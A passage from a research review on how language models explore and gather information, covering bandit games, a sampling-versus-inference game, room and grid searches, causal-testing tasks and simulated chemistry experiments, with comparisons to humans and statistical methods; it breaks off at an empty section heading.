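*Failing to Explore* compared some models with and without reasoning on searches with a fixed number of tries. In the hidden-landscape task with 36 tries, GPT-5-mini found points worth 0.85 of the maximum on average without reasoning and 0.61 with it, while a simple program reached 0.94. GPT-5-nano improved a little with reasoning, from 0.41 to 0.48. Reasoning also lowered GPT-5-mini's score, from 0.67 to 0.53, in a tree task where certain branches offered good early rewards and then stopped improving. These figures come from one instance of each task, though tests on 50 instances confirmed that the simple programs did better overall.

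The same study also divided the tries among several independent runs and kept the best result. This helped, even though the study proves that in these tasks splitting the tries cannot beat the best possible single run. The gain makes sense if the models settle on a choice early, because each run can get stuck on a different choice, and one of those may be good. In that case, the variety comes from restarting the model and isn't evidence either way about whether the model seeks information.

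*OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, examined 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them the model settled too early on a mediocre strategy, and in 27 it found useful information but later failed to use it. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often Gemini explores well. The two-peaked pattern of 2024 reappeared in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), where models chose between two other agents for 50 rounds and mostly stayed with one of them, whether or not it was the right choice.

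Under noisy measurement, newer models can also err in the opposite direction. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), scripted strategies used between 24% and 38% of their measurements to re-test something they had already measured. Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning on used 69%, which was too much. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final pick rested on a single reading in 78% of runs, and that reading could easily have been luck.

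### Passing by noise or luck

Frequent lock-in is good evidence against effective exploration, because bad luck alone can't explain a 50% failure rate when UCB fails 2% of the time on the same task. But lock-in doesn't identify the cause, since a model can also get stuck because it misreads its record or relies on a misleading name.

The absence of lock-in is much less informative, because random choices also prevent it. Consider an agent that makes the greedy choice 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the five buttons at random. In a game where the best button never looks best, the agent still presses it by chance in 6% of rounds, and it misses that button 50 times in a row in fewer than 5% of such games. Its evenness score after 100 rounds is a little under 0.2, about the same as UCB's, so it passes both tests without taking account of what it doesn't know.

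Adding noise to a language model can also lower its reward. In the game where one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 at temperature zero switched after only 1% of unrewarded trials. At a temperature of 2, it switched after 51% of them, and its reward fell from 74 to 50 per hundred trials.

Low regret is also weak evidence of exploration. In the 200-round games of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the greedy policy and Thompson sampling had almost the same median score (0.60 and 0.59, where 1 means always pressing the best button). Yet greedy abandoned the best button in 47% of games and Thompson sampling in almost none. The median doesn't reflect these failures because slightly more than half of the greedy games went well. On the easier task, greedy had a higher median score than either UCB or Thompson sampling despite suffix failures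 in 19% of games. Training can also lower regret while increasing suffix failures, as it did for the models trained on bandits in *When Greedy Wins*.

A high score can also come from a preference for one answer, as with the models that started on Planet X. In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) told small open models in words whether each try of a slot machine had earned a token. Qwen3-4B chose the best machine 89.2% of the time, against 51.1% for Thompson sampling. They interpret this as learning from language alone. But in the game with two machines, the better one was always machine 2, so a model that always answered "2" would have scored 100%. The baselines for that game also look wrong. Random choice scored 31.8%, when it should score about 50% with two machines. That is close to the 32.1% expected from averaging over games with two, three, four and five machines, so the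 comparison may mix different games.

Closely matching a good algorithm's performance over a whole run does not show that a model uses the same method. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on bandit games until their performance closely tracked that of Thompson sampling. The researchers then altered the record of past choices without changing any arm's counts or totals. These changes would not have affected Thompson sampling's probability of choosing each arm, but they did change the transformers' probabilities.

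## Tasks that separate gathering information from using it

A player in a bandit game can lose reward by collecting poor evidence or by misreading good evidence, and the final score doesn't show which happened. Every choice also earns reward, so a player who keeps pressing one button may be doing it for the reward rather than to learn more. Some tasks avoid both problems by letting the player collect observations first and scoring only what comes afterwards. Immediate reward then can't explain which observations the player chose, and the experimenter can calculate how well an ideal player would have done with the same observations.

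### A game in which samples earn nothing

The clearest example is a game by Guiomar and colleagues. Each of four buttons shows red or green when the player presses it. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. The player knows in advance how many samples they will get, between 2 and 15, and after taking them names the button that favours red. A correct answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100, while the colours earn nothing. In every round the game hides up to three buttons at random.

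An ideal player answers correctly in 41.7% of games with 2 samples and 83.4% of games with 15, and averages 67.8% over all lengths. Guiomar and colleagues calculated these figures exactly by working backwards from the final answer through all 490,314 possible tallies of reds and greens. The 46 people in the study, who played 100 games each, were right about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

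The study then splits each player's shortfall into two parts:

sampling loss = ideal success rate − success rate of ideal answers based on the player's own samples

inference loss = success rate of ideal answers based on the player's own samples − actual success rate

If people had always given the ideal answer based on their samples, they would have been right in about 66.5% of games. They therefore collected nearly the best possible evidence, with a sampling loss of only 1.5 percentage points, but their mistakes in interpreting it led to an inference loss of 5.8 points.

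### Why the least familiar button is the wrong choice

The best button to sample in this game is always the visible one that is currently most likely to be the biased button. A player who samples the least-tried button instead will do worse, for example in a game with two samples and no hidden buttons.

Suppose the first press of A shows red. A now has a 37.5% chance of being the biased button, and B, C and D have about 21% each. If the player tries B next, A remains the best answer (or ties with B) whatever colour B shows, so the new information leaves the chance of a correct answer at 37.5%. If the player presses A again, a second red raises A's chance to 52%, while a green lowers it to 11% and makes another button the better answer. Averaged over both outcomes, the second press of A raises the chance of a correct answer to 44%.

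Uncertainty still matters here, but the number of tries is a bad measure of it. After three reds in a row from A, the chance that A is the biased button is 66%, and the chance for each of the others is 11%. The player has tried A most but is least sure of its type, because 66% is closer to 50% than 11% is. In general, if p is the chance that a button is the biased one, the variance of the player's belief about its type is p(1 − p), and the button most likely to be biased always has the largest variance or ties for it.

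For the same reason, people's low sampling loss is weak evidence of directed exploration. A button's chance of showing red is 0.5 + 0.4p, so a player who merely likes seeing red, and who keeps good track of the evidence, would choose exactly the same samples as the ideal player. The game rules out greed for points but not a preference for red. A high sampling loss means that a player's samples follow the evidence too loosely, not that the player is too greedy.

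Whether sampling the likeliest button is ideal also depends on the chosen odds. Guiomar and colleagues found other versions of the game, such as one with three buttons, a weaker bias and nothing hidden, where it is slightly worse than ideal. But the largest loss they found was 0.23 percentage points, too small to separate the two rules in practice. Adding a button whose colour reveals something about the other buttons, like the extra button in Russo and Van Roy's example, would separate them much better.

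### Where people and models lose

Guiomar and colleagues tested 28 language models, eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort. The table shows the losses, in percentage points, for five of those eight.

| Player | Sampling loss, low effort | Sampling loss, high effort | Inference loss, low effort | Inference loss, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
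| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| Grok 3 mini | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| People | 1.5 | – | 5.8 | – |

(People have a single value for each loss, which appears in the low-effort column.)

Across the eight models, high effort cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 points and sampling loss by only 3.0. At high effort, the models lost more from sampling (5.1 on average) than from inference (2.9), the reverse of the human pattern. Every model sampled worse than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in every case except Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort, whose sampling loss was 2.8. In bandit tasks, Harris and Slivkins likewise found reasoning models most promising for exploitation.

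Part of the contrast between 10.9 and 3.0 arises because poor sampling can lose fewer points than poor inference. At low effort, GPT-5 chose its samples almost without regard to the evidence and lost about 7 points, whereas ignoring the evidence in the final answer can lose around 40. But high effort also removed a larger share of the inference loss (nearly four fifths) than of the sampling loss (a little over a third).

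Extra computation doesn't explain the difference in improvement either. At high effort, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning per sampling round and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, so it used more tokens on sampling, which improved less.

Invalid choices complicate the comparison with people. A model could waste a round by naming a hidden button, which the graphical interface prevented people from doing. But even on valid choices, people followed the ideal rule more closely than the models did, especially when the likeliest button was hidden and they had to choose another. Guiomar and colleagues scored each valid sample by dividing the probability that the chosen button was the biased one by the same probability for the likeliest visible button. A score of 1 is ideal, and the models' average rose from 0.67 at low effort to 0.75 at high effort.

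Training on millions of human decisions did not help Binz and colleagues' model Centaur, which performed near chance and no better than comparable Llama models.

### What reasoning changes

In one 15-round game, gpt-oss-20b received the same record at both effort levels. Button C had shown red 5 times out of 7 and button A 3 times out of 4. At low effort, the model mentioned in its reasoning only that C had come up red twice, and it answered C. At high effort, it listed every round, counted the colours for each button and answered A, which was correct. The exact probabilities are 44% for A and 29% for C.

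The high-effort answer was right, but the model reached it by comparing the share of reds (75% against 71%), which is not the ideal calculation. By that rule, a button with one red out of one would rank above a button with nine reds out of ten, though the second is about 22 times as likely to be the biased one. A model that compares shares of red might also try every button a fair number of times, and so spread its samples too evenly.

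Whether the models did this is an open question. They were exploring by the wrong rule if their misplaced samples went mostly to the least-tried buttons, but were just inconsistent if the samples followed no pattern. Guiomar and colleagues fitted the choices with an equation that has terms for memory, habit, label preferences and how closely choices follow the evidence. The equation can't separate these two explanations because it has no term for how often the player has already sampled a button.

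The fitted equation shows which weaknesses go with which losses. Differences in how sharply a player's final answer follows its beliefs account for 63% of the variation in inference loss between models. For sampling loss, the largest share (27%) comes from differences in memory, meaning how equally the player weighs early and late evidence. High effort brought memory close to the ideal and made final answers sharper, but it changed the sampling rule less. So a model can end the game with roughly the right beliefs even if it didn't use its beliefs well when choosing samples.

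Guiomar and colleagues also recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, while it played 50 games at each effort level. They averaged these numbers over the last five tokens of reasoning in each round and fitted a probe (a simple linear formula) to predict the model's choice. Probes fitted at each effort level predicted choices well, with an R² above 0.8, but a probe fitted at one level failed at the other.

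In the 15-round game above, the activations at high effort started close to their typical pattern for choosing C. They moved away in round 12, shortly after the evidence had come to favor A, and settled near the pattern for A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near the pattern for C throughout. This agrees with the fitted equation, but it is a correlation from a single game. The last few tokens of reasoning often state the answer, so the probe may be detecting a choice the model has already written down. The probe also predicts only which button the model chose and does not measure how uncertain the model was about the others.

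### Scoring exploration by what the findings allow

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to mazes and grids of rooms, which give an agent more to search than four buttons do. The rooms contain balls worth 1 to 10 points, and the agent can collect at most three per episode. The layout stays the same across episodes, and the agent's instructions are to explore and gather information about the balls.

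After each episode, a program calculates the highest score achievable using only what the agent has seen so far. The difference between this score and the best possible score is the exploration gap, because only missing information can cause it. The difference between this score and the agent's actual score is the exploitation gap. The two gaps add up to the regret.

In the study's example, the best possible score is 15. An agent takes the only route it knows, which is worth 9, so its regret is 6, all of it from lack of exploration. In the next episode, the agent takes a detour that earns only 3 but reveals a route worth 12. Its regret doubles to 12 even though its exploration gap falls from 6 to 3, so measuring regret alone would make useful exploration look like a mistake.

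Separating information gathering from its use changes how some models compare. In the final episode in the rooms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower regret than OpenAI's o1-mini (0.38 against 0.43, as a share of the best score), but a larger exploration gap (0.29 against 0.06). Claude found less but collected more because it made better use of what it had found. Over the whole experiment, it visited 58% of the rooms, compared with 88% for o1-mini.

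A random walk visited 69% of the rooms and had an exploration gap of 0.32. Of the 11 models, only o1-mini, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a clearly smaller gap. All 11 date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The measure also records what an agent found but not why it went there, so an agent can narrow the gap by wandering, as the random walk did, without preferring rooms it hasn't seen.

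Calculating the best use of an agent's findings requires full knowledge of the environment. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) instead gives each model's findings to the same second agent, so that differences in the second agent's success reflect how well each model explored.

### Hidden peaks and tempting branches

In *Failing to Explore*, the agent searches a hidden curve over the numbers from 0 to 10, which has one tall, narrow peak and seven others at most a quarter as high. Its score is the best value it has found by the end, so a low reading only uses up one try. The program that beat the models spreads 80% of its tries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found so far.

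An agent that misses the tall peak can score only about 0.25, so GPT-5-mini, which averaged 0.61 with reasoning, probably missed it in close to half of its runs. When the budget rose from 36 to 48 tries, GPT-5's average fell from 0.85 to 0.72, while the simple program's rose from 0.94 to 0.97. The study ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, so these are not its best possible results.

In the tree task, the branches that look promising at first soon stop improving, while others start low and rise steadily to the best values at their ends. An agent has to continue down an unpromising branch to discover that it is good. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B tended to follow whichever branch it had entered to the end, regardless of the values it found.

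In the third task, the agent sets 15 true-or-false switches and learns only how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of them are copies of one condition that depends on four switches, so meeting it earns two thirds of the maximum score. A random setting of all the switches has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting that condition, and 36 random settings have a 90% chance of meeting it at least once. Qwen2.5-7B instead changed only a few switches at a time, which reveals almost nothing about that condition.

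Trying random settings is a good way to search here because partial results give no clue to the answer. Doing worse than the simple program therefore shows that a model varied its guesses too little, but not whether it was ignoring its uncertainty.

When the software replaced Qwen2.5-7B's full history with six periodic summaries over the course of a run, the model's average on the hidden landscape rose from 0.33 to 0.62. But the summaries supplied part of the strategy, because they listed the unexplored gaps in the range and included a question about whether the model was stuck near a local peak. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly reports that agents often failed to investigate systematically by themselves and that structured guidance consistently improved their performance.

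### Counting mistakes on a map

A score based on findings doesn't distinguish an agent that searched well from one that was lucky, so Park and colleagues judge each move on their grid maps by what the agent could usefully do at that moment. If it knows of no task ready to complete, it has to explore, and any unvisited cell next to its explored area is a sensible target. If the final goal is ready, it has to go there. If it knows of a ready task but the final goal isn't ready, it may either explore or complete that task.

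A move that brings the agent no closer to any sensible target is an error. This test alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two equally distant targets, since each step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also calculate a staleness score over the moves since the agent last made progress:

S = c + e + n, with c = (number of different links used) − (number of different cells visited) + 1.

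A link joins two neighbouring cells. The term c counts closed loops, e counts each use of a link after the second, and n counts each visit to a cell after the second. Walking to the end of a corridor and back adds nothing to these counts, because the agent uses each link only twice. Walking once around a block of four explored cells uses four links and four cells, so c rises from 0 to 1 and the move that closes the loop is an error.

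Unlike exploration errors, exploitation errors hardly predicted success (R² = 0.006). This is partly due to the design, since an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found, and an agent that finds nothing has few opportunities for exploitation errors. The comparison shows that finding things was the bottleneck on these maps, but not that models are generally better at using information than at collecting it.

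An agent can also make few errors by following a fixed routine, such as sweeping the map row by row, without estimating how much it would learn from any cell. The error count detects wasteful exploration, but a further test would be needed to show that an agent prefers the more informative of two efficient moves.

Newer models still differ widely in how efficiently they search. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents move across a mostly hidden image of a handwritten digit. Claude Fable 5 uncovered around 80% of the pen strokes with few repeat visits. In one setting, GPT-5.6 Terra returned to places it had already seen in 46.1% of its moves, even though the software gave it a map. Agents that had to rely on their full history of views often stopped searching too early, so part of the difficulty is still keeping track of what they have seen.

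### Gathering first and acting later

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, found that most of the models they tested did use energy to gather information, and did so at a sensible time. Their agents had to collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door, seeing only the cells around them. A scan widened the view for one step, and a measurement revealed the contents of nearby unknown cells. Both used energy, and neither brought the agent closer to the door.

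GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scanned and measured mostly in their first steps, then mainly moved. The prompt did not tell them to gather information first. An agent that explores in a directed way should show this pattern, because information gathered early is useful for longer. Qwen3, running without reasoning, hardly scanned or measured. It spent much of its energy interacting with tiles and finished only one of its 150 games.

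GPT-5 mini gathered the most information early on, but this did not clearly lead to more success. On the smallest grid, it succeeded in only 34% of its games, compared with 48% to 50% for the other three. Its successful games there were shorter, averaging 23 steps compared with 31 to 43, but these averages leave out failed games, so they may partly reflect which games it succeeded in.

The timing is suggestive, but the model could also be following a fixed habit of looking around first, or stopping its scans because its energy is low. As the experimenters raised the share of unknown cells, GPT-5 mini's average number of measurements rose steadily from 0 to 2.6. With only five games at each level, this is limited evidence that the model measures more when there is more to find out, rather than following a fixed habit. The disruptions in the game offer a better test. The software periodically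 moved the agent to another place on the grid and changed how reliable its actions were, which should make new information worth gathering again. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe scanning and measuring declining toward zero, with no recovery after these events.

A model can decide reasonably when to look for information and still choose its individual observations badly, so good timing in the grid game is compatible with the poor sampling that Guiomar and colleagues found. In their game, the rules fix when the player samples and the player chooses only which button to press, whereas the grid game lets the agent decide whether and when to look.

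### Choosing one's own tests

An observation's value also depends on whether it suits a particular learner's questions. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* with a machine that lights up when certain "special" objects are on it. There are four objects and two possible rules. Under the "any" rule, one special object is enough to light the machine, and under the "all" rule, every special object has to be on it. With 16 possible sets of special objects and two rules, a learner starts with 32 possibilities.

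The "all" rule is harder to discover because its results rule out fewer possibilities. If a single object lights the machine, about 10 of the 32 possibilities remain. If two objects light it together, about 15 remain, since either object alone might have been enough. Samiei and colleagues measure the information from a test in bits, as log₂(possibilities before / possibilities after). The first result gives about 1.7 bits and the second about 1.1.

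The 306 adults formed three equal groups. People in the first group chose their own tests and decided when to stop. Each person in the second group saw the tests and results of a partner from the first. Each person in the third group proposed tests but saw the results of a partner's tests instead. The table shows the share of people who answered correctly when the "all" rule applied.

| Group | Found exactly the right objects | Picked the right rule |
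|---|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched a partner's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw a partner's results | 12% | 57% |

The first two groups had the same evidence, so the advantage of choosing can't come from better tests in general. Choosing probably helped because people picked tests that addressed the explanations they were considering, and a partner was considering different ones. The third group did little better than guessing the set of objects, which would be right about one time in 16. Planning tests didn't help people who never saw the results, and results that didn't match the plan seem to have confused them. Under the easier "any" rule, those who chose their own tests also did best, but the differences between groups were smaller.

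The study leaves the same question open for language models. All six models chose their own tests, so there is no passive condition against which to check Samiei and colleagues' claim that models do not consistently gain from choosing.

The results do show how well the models investigated. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 games with the "all" rule and in all 24 with the "any" rule. Adults who chose their own tests did so in 34 of 51 "all" cases and 48 of 51 "any" cases. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful "all" games, slightly fewer than the 11.2 averaged by successful adults. DeepSeek's non-reasoning chat model succeeded in only one of 24 "all" games. The study emphasises that even strong models generally fall short of the top human performers, but it defines that group as people who answered everything correctly, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

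Researchers could easily add a passive condition for models by giving each model the record of another model's tests. The prompt would contain the same kind of list in both conditions, without the sense of control that might motivate a person. If a model still did better with its own tests, it would likely be because it had chosen them to reduce its own uncertainty.

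## Choosing scientific experiments

A chemist may have thousands of possible reactions to choose from, a budget to run fifty, and a good idea of which are likely to work. Two studies from autumn 2026 put language models in this position, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the models stayed close to experiments they had already seen, although they wrote constantly about exploring. In the other, the best model reached the same results as human experts with less than half the computing time.

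### Bayesian optimisation

The standard statistical method for this problem is Bayesian optimisation. A model, often a Gaussian process, learns from the experiments run so far and predicts the result of every untested candidate, with a standard deviation for each prediction. A selection rule uses both numbers to pick the next batch of experiments, the laboratory runs them, and the model updates its predictions.

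In a bandit game, the agent learns about an arm only by choosing it, but testing a chemical reaction also gives information about similar reactions. Untested reactions can therefore differ in how uncertain their results are. The standard deviation of the predicted result will be small if a reaction differs from a tested one only in temperature, and large if the catalyst, base and solvent all differ.

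Suppose the best yield so far is 80. The table compares a small variation on that reaction with an unfamiliar one.

| Candidate | Predicted yield (Q) | Standard deviation (S) | UCB score (Q + 2S) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small variation | 78 | 2 | 82 | 0.17 |
| Unfamiliar reaction | 70 | 12 | 94 | 1.36 |

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the current best, counting a failure as zero. With f* for the best result so far, the formula is

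EI = (Q − f*)·Φ(z) + S·g(z), with z = (Q − f*) / S,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and g is its density. A greedy rule would run the small variation, but UCB and expected improvement both favour the unfamiliar reaction.

Expected improvement favours uncertain candidates even in the last round, when nobody can use the information any more. The chemist keeps the best result of the whole campaign, so a failure wastes only one experiment, while a lucky success improves the final result. Picking uncertain candidates could therefore be a sensible gamble rather than directed exploration. Avoiding them is harder to justify, at least early on, because trying some could both produce a better result and provide information for later rounds.

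### Five models in simulated laboratories

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets covering proteins, chemical reactions, peptides, metal catalysts and molecules for solar cells. Earlier studies had tested most or all of the combinations in the laboratory or by computer simulation, so a program could look up the result of each experiment a model proposed. One dataset has 1,728 versions of a reaction, differing in base, ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), solvent, temperature and concentration. The model proposed five per round for ten rounds. The two protein datasets each have about 150,000 candidates, of which the model could propose 100.

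The prompts came with three levels of background information. The first named every chemical and described its properties. The second kept the properties but replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1". The third removed the chemistry, replacing the ligands with vehicles ("Pickup", "Minivan") and the bases with plants. Models answered directly, reasoned first, or reasoned with the help of a statistical tool.

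No version of the models clearly beat the average statistical method across the datasets. Giving the models full background information rather than none helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, though the error range is −0.2 to 2.6 batches. The information helped the models beat the best statistical method on two datasets but sometimes made their results worse on others.

GPT-5.4's choice of ligands shows how seeing real names can hurt. The best ligand for the reaction above is the obscure CgMe-PPh, while X-Phos is the most widely cited strong ligand for reactions of this general type. When GPT-5.4 saw the real names, X-Phos made up 63% of its selections and CgMe-PPh 6%. When vehicle names replaced the real ones, X-Phos fell to 12% and CgMe-PPh rose to 49%. In its reasoning, GPT-5.4 called CgMe-PPh "unknown, high risk" and often added that it "may be high-value exploration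 target", but then usually left it out. A directed explorer with several rounds left would see that description as a reason to test the ligand at least once.

### How uncertain the chosen candidates were

To measure what the models were looking for, Akke and colleagues fitted the equation

P(x) ∝ exp( V·Q(x) + U·S(x) )

to their choices, with Q and S in standardised units. This is the softmax equation from the bandit studies without the habit term. V corresponds to β and U to β·φ, so a positive U means that the player favours uncertain candidates. The same Gaussian process supplied Q and S for every language model and every statistical rule.

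When reasoning models were shown no chemistry, they had a V between 2.1 and 2.4 and a U between −2.9 and −2.6. A candidate with uncertainty one standard unit higher therefore needed a predicted value about 1.2 units higher to be equally attractive. Reasoning models had a lower U than every selection rule that uses a predictive model, including the greedy rule, which ignores uncertainty.

The comparison with the statistical rules is better evidence than the minus sign. Each rule relied on its own model, not the shared Gaussian process, and a similar mismatch gave UCB a strongly negative φ in the game with four drifting machines. But here the mismatch affects the statistical rules too, and the language models still rank lowest. The ranking on U also hardly changed when the researchers varied the Gaussian process's settings.

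A simpler measure, novelty, supports the same conclusion. It is the share of a choice's components that differ from the most similar candidate already tested. Novelty was lower than for random picks by about 0.3 for the reasoning models, 0.25 for the greedy rule and 0.15 for UCB.

The models might have stayed close to known candidates because they gave more weight to the chemistry literature than to the new data. To test this, Akke and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to read the reasoning and estimate the probability the first model assigned to each option being part of the best candidate. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind, because if it could, it would already have made that change. Its beliefs should therefore move, on average, only as much as its uncertainty falls.

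For example, suppose an agent considers two ligands equally likely to be best. It measures its uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.5. Evidence that justifies an 80/20 split lowers the uncertainty to 0.32, a fall of 0.18. The squared changes in the two probabilities also add up to 0.18. If the agent first jumps to 95/5 and later returns to 80/20, the squared changes add up to 0.45 for the same fall in uncertainty, so it has overreacted.

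All five models overreacted on every dataset in the analysis. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as in later rounds. Errors in measuring beliefs can make even a rational agent appear to overreact, but the researchers corrected for this and checked the correction on a simulated rational agent. The average result makes excessive trust in the literature an unlikely general explanation, though there may be exceptions such as GPT-5.4 and X-Phos.

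### What the models wrote and what they chose

The model mentioned exploring in 92% of its reasoning traces. A typical trace contained about seven hypotheses. Roughly 45% of these supported choosing options that had done well, and 40% supported trying untested or uncertain ones.

GPT-5-mini also scored each trace from 0 to 1 for its intention to explore. Akke and colleagues compared this score with the choices that followed, adjusting for exploration being easier and more common early in a campaign. For reasoning models without the tool, the score had no detectable relation to novelty or to rarity (how seldom the chosen options appear in earlier experiments). It had a weak positive relation to coverage gain, the number of options the model used for the first time.

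The researchers nevertheless consider the intention sincere, because the models acted on it. In 94% of the exploratory hypotheses, the model named at least one option that it then included in its batch. Many of these matches could occur by chance, because a batch contains many options. Five randomly chosen reactions would include any given temperature 87% of the time, any given solvent 76% and any given ligand 35%. The models chose options they had argued against only about 10% to 25% of the time, which is better evidence that their written reasoning is related to their choices.

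Both findings make sense if the models explore one component at a time. Suppose the best reaction so far uses X-Phos, and the model's stated intention is to explore a new ligand. It replaces X-Phos and keeps the base, solvent, temperature and concentration. This matches the stated intention and raises coverage, because the ligand is new. But four of the five components match a tested reaction, so the novelty is 0.2, the lowest possible score for an untested reaction. This would also explain why intention was related to coverage but not to novelty. Akke and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

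### Lack of ability or lack of intention

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to explore but cannot identify the most informative candidates. They attribute this to what they call context-stickiness, a tendency to build each new proposal around the experiments listed in the prompt.

One test supports their view. They added an instruction to every round telling the model to consider every candidate, and to think about both increasing the result and reducing uncertainty for later rounds. Novelty, rarity and coverage did not change significantly. When the prompt contained no chemistry, U rose slightly, by between 0.04 and 0.44 from a starting value of about −2.8. "Make sure to explore" had a much larger effect on Qwen3-32B in the three-armed bandit, where following the instruction only requires trying all three arms. With 1,728 reactions, the model also has to work out which ones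 its data leave most uncertain.

This was a single sentence, however, and most models already wrote about exploration without it. The standard prompt described the task as "active learning" and asked for choices that "maximize discovery potential", so the 92% partly reflects the prompt's vocabulary. A model can repeat such language without giving information any weight in its choice. A failure to find uncertain options does not easily explain how GPT-5.4 treated CgMe-PPh, because its response had identified that option as uncertain.

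Lack of ability is still the better general explanation, but the models may also interpret exploration more narrowly than the researchers do. Chemists often change one component of a successful reaction at a time. This approach becomes a weakness when the best reactions need several changes at once, and a fair test of ability would include that fact in the prompt.

### Removing the record of past experiments

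Some models could use a tool that runs the same statistical methods as the competing rules. The model chooses a rule (highest prediction, UCB or expected improvement), and the tool returns a ranked list of untested candidates with their predicted values and variances. With the tool, the models closed about half of the gap in U between them and the rules that seek out uncertainty. Their stated intention to explore also became positively related to all three measures of exploration.

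Akke and colleagues then removed the table of past experiments from the prompt. The tool still used the results, but the model could no longer read them. The model's U rose to about the level of Thompson sampling, and its intentions matched its choices more closely.

The model had lost both the table of past results and the option of filtering the tool's list by component, so the researchers tested each change separately with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without chemistry in the prompt, removing only the table raised U by 0.4 to 1.3, while removing only the filters raised it by 0.0 to 0.5. Removing the table was therefore the main cause of the difference.

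This is good causal evidence that the record affects the choices, but not that the model can explore well without the record. A model with no record has little besides the tool's list to base its choices on, and the tool has already done the difficult work of ranking the candidates. If the model requests the UCB ranking and copies the top five rows, its choices will match UCB's whatever its own abilities are. This could even explain the closer match between intention and choice, because the model could request the UCB ranking when its intention is to explore and the highest predictions when it isn't, and the tool would find suitable candidates in both cases.

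The model still contributes by deciding when to explore and which of the tool's candidates to accept. In one example, the tool recommended more reactions with an untested ligand, PPhMe2. Qwen3.5 noted the high uncertainty but replied that its batch already contained two such reactions, and filled the remaining places with X-Phos. The objection was reasonable because the tool ignores pending experiments when it ranks candidates.

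An experimenter could separate the tool's contribution from the model's by having the tool return untested candidates in random order, along with their predicted values and variances. A model that can weigh uncertainty should still pick informative candidates when it has no ranking to copy. Counting how many of the final choices came straight from the top of the tool's list would also help, and others can do this because Akke and colleagues published the traces.

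Exploring more did not clearly improve scores. Without the record of earlier results, scores were about the same on average and slightly lower in one of the conditions with full chemical information. Local search works well on some of these datasets, and a model without access to earlier results cannot combine them with its knowledge of chemistry.

### Changing one variable at a time

*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* treats small, controlled changes as good practice. Its agents set the values of variables such as A, B and C, observe the result D and try to find the formula that connects them. The study calls a step strategic if it changes exactly one variable from the previous step, repeated if it collects the same data point again, and random if it changes several variables at once. The table shows the average share of each type of step for three models.

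| Model | Condition | Strategic | Repeated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | No help | 31% | 4% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Step-by-step guidance | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No help | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Step-by-step guidance | 91% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No help | 26% | 2% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Step-by-step guidance | 92% | 0% | 8% |

The guidance told the models to change one variable at a time, so the shift mainly shows that they could follow the instruction. The guidance also prompted them to interpret each result and checked their hypotheses. Together, these three kinds of help raised the share of formulas found from 12.6% to 24.7% for Llama and from 6.3% to 20.1% for Qwen2.5-32B.

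Better data alone helped less. The researchers collected the observations in advance, changing one variable at a time, so the models only had to reason about them. Qwen2.5-32B improved from 4.6% to 10.3%, Llama stayed at 14.9%, and GPT-4o fell from 21.8% to 16.7%. Much of the difficulty for these older models was therefore in working out the formula.

The labels describe the form of a step, not what the agent could learn from it. Suppose an agent is deciding between D = A·B and D = A + B − 1, and A and B are both 1. Changing only A or only B to 3 gives D = 3 under either formula. Changing both to 3 gives 9 under the first formula and 5 under the second, which tells the agent which formula is right, but the study would label this step random. The study acknowledges that some random steps may be deliberate tests of a hypothesis and that it did not distinguish the agents' intentions. Only the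 repeated steps are certainly uninformative, because the results have no noise.

The single-component changes that count as strategic here would receive the lowest novelty score in Akke and colleagues' study. Neither the strategic label nor the novelty score measures how much an experiment would reduce the agent's uncertainty, because that depends on what the agent already believes.

### A model that beat the experts

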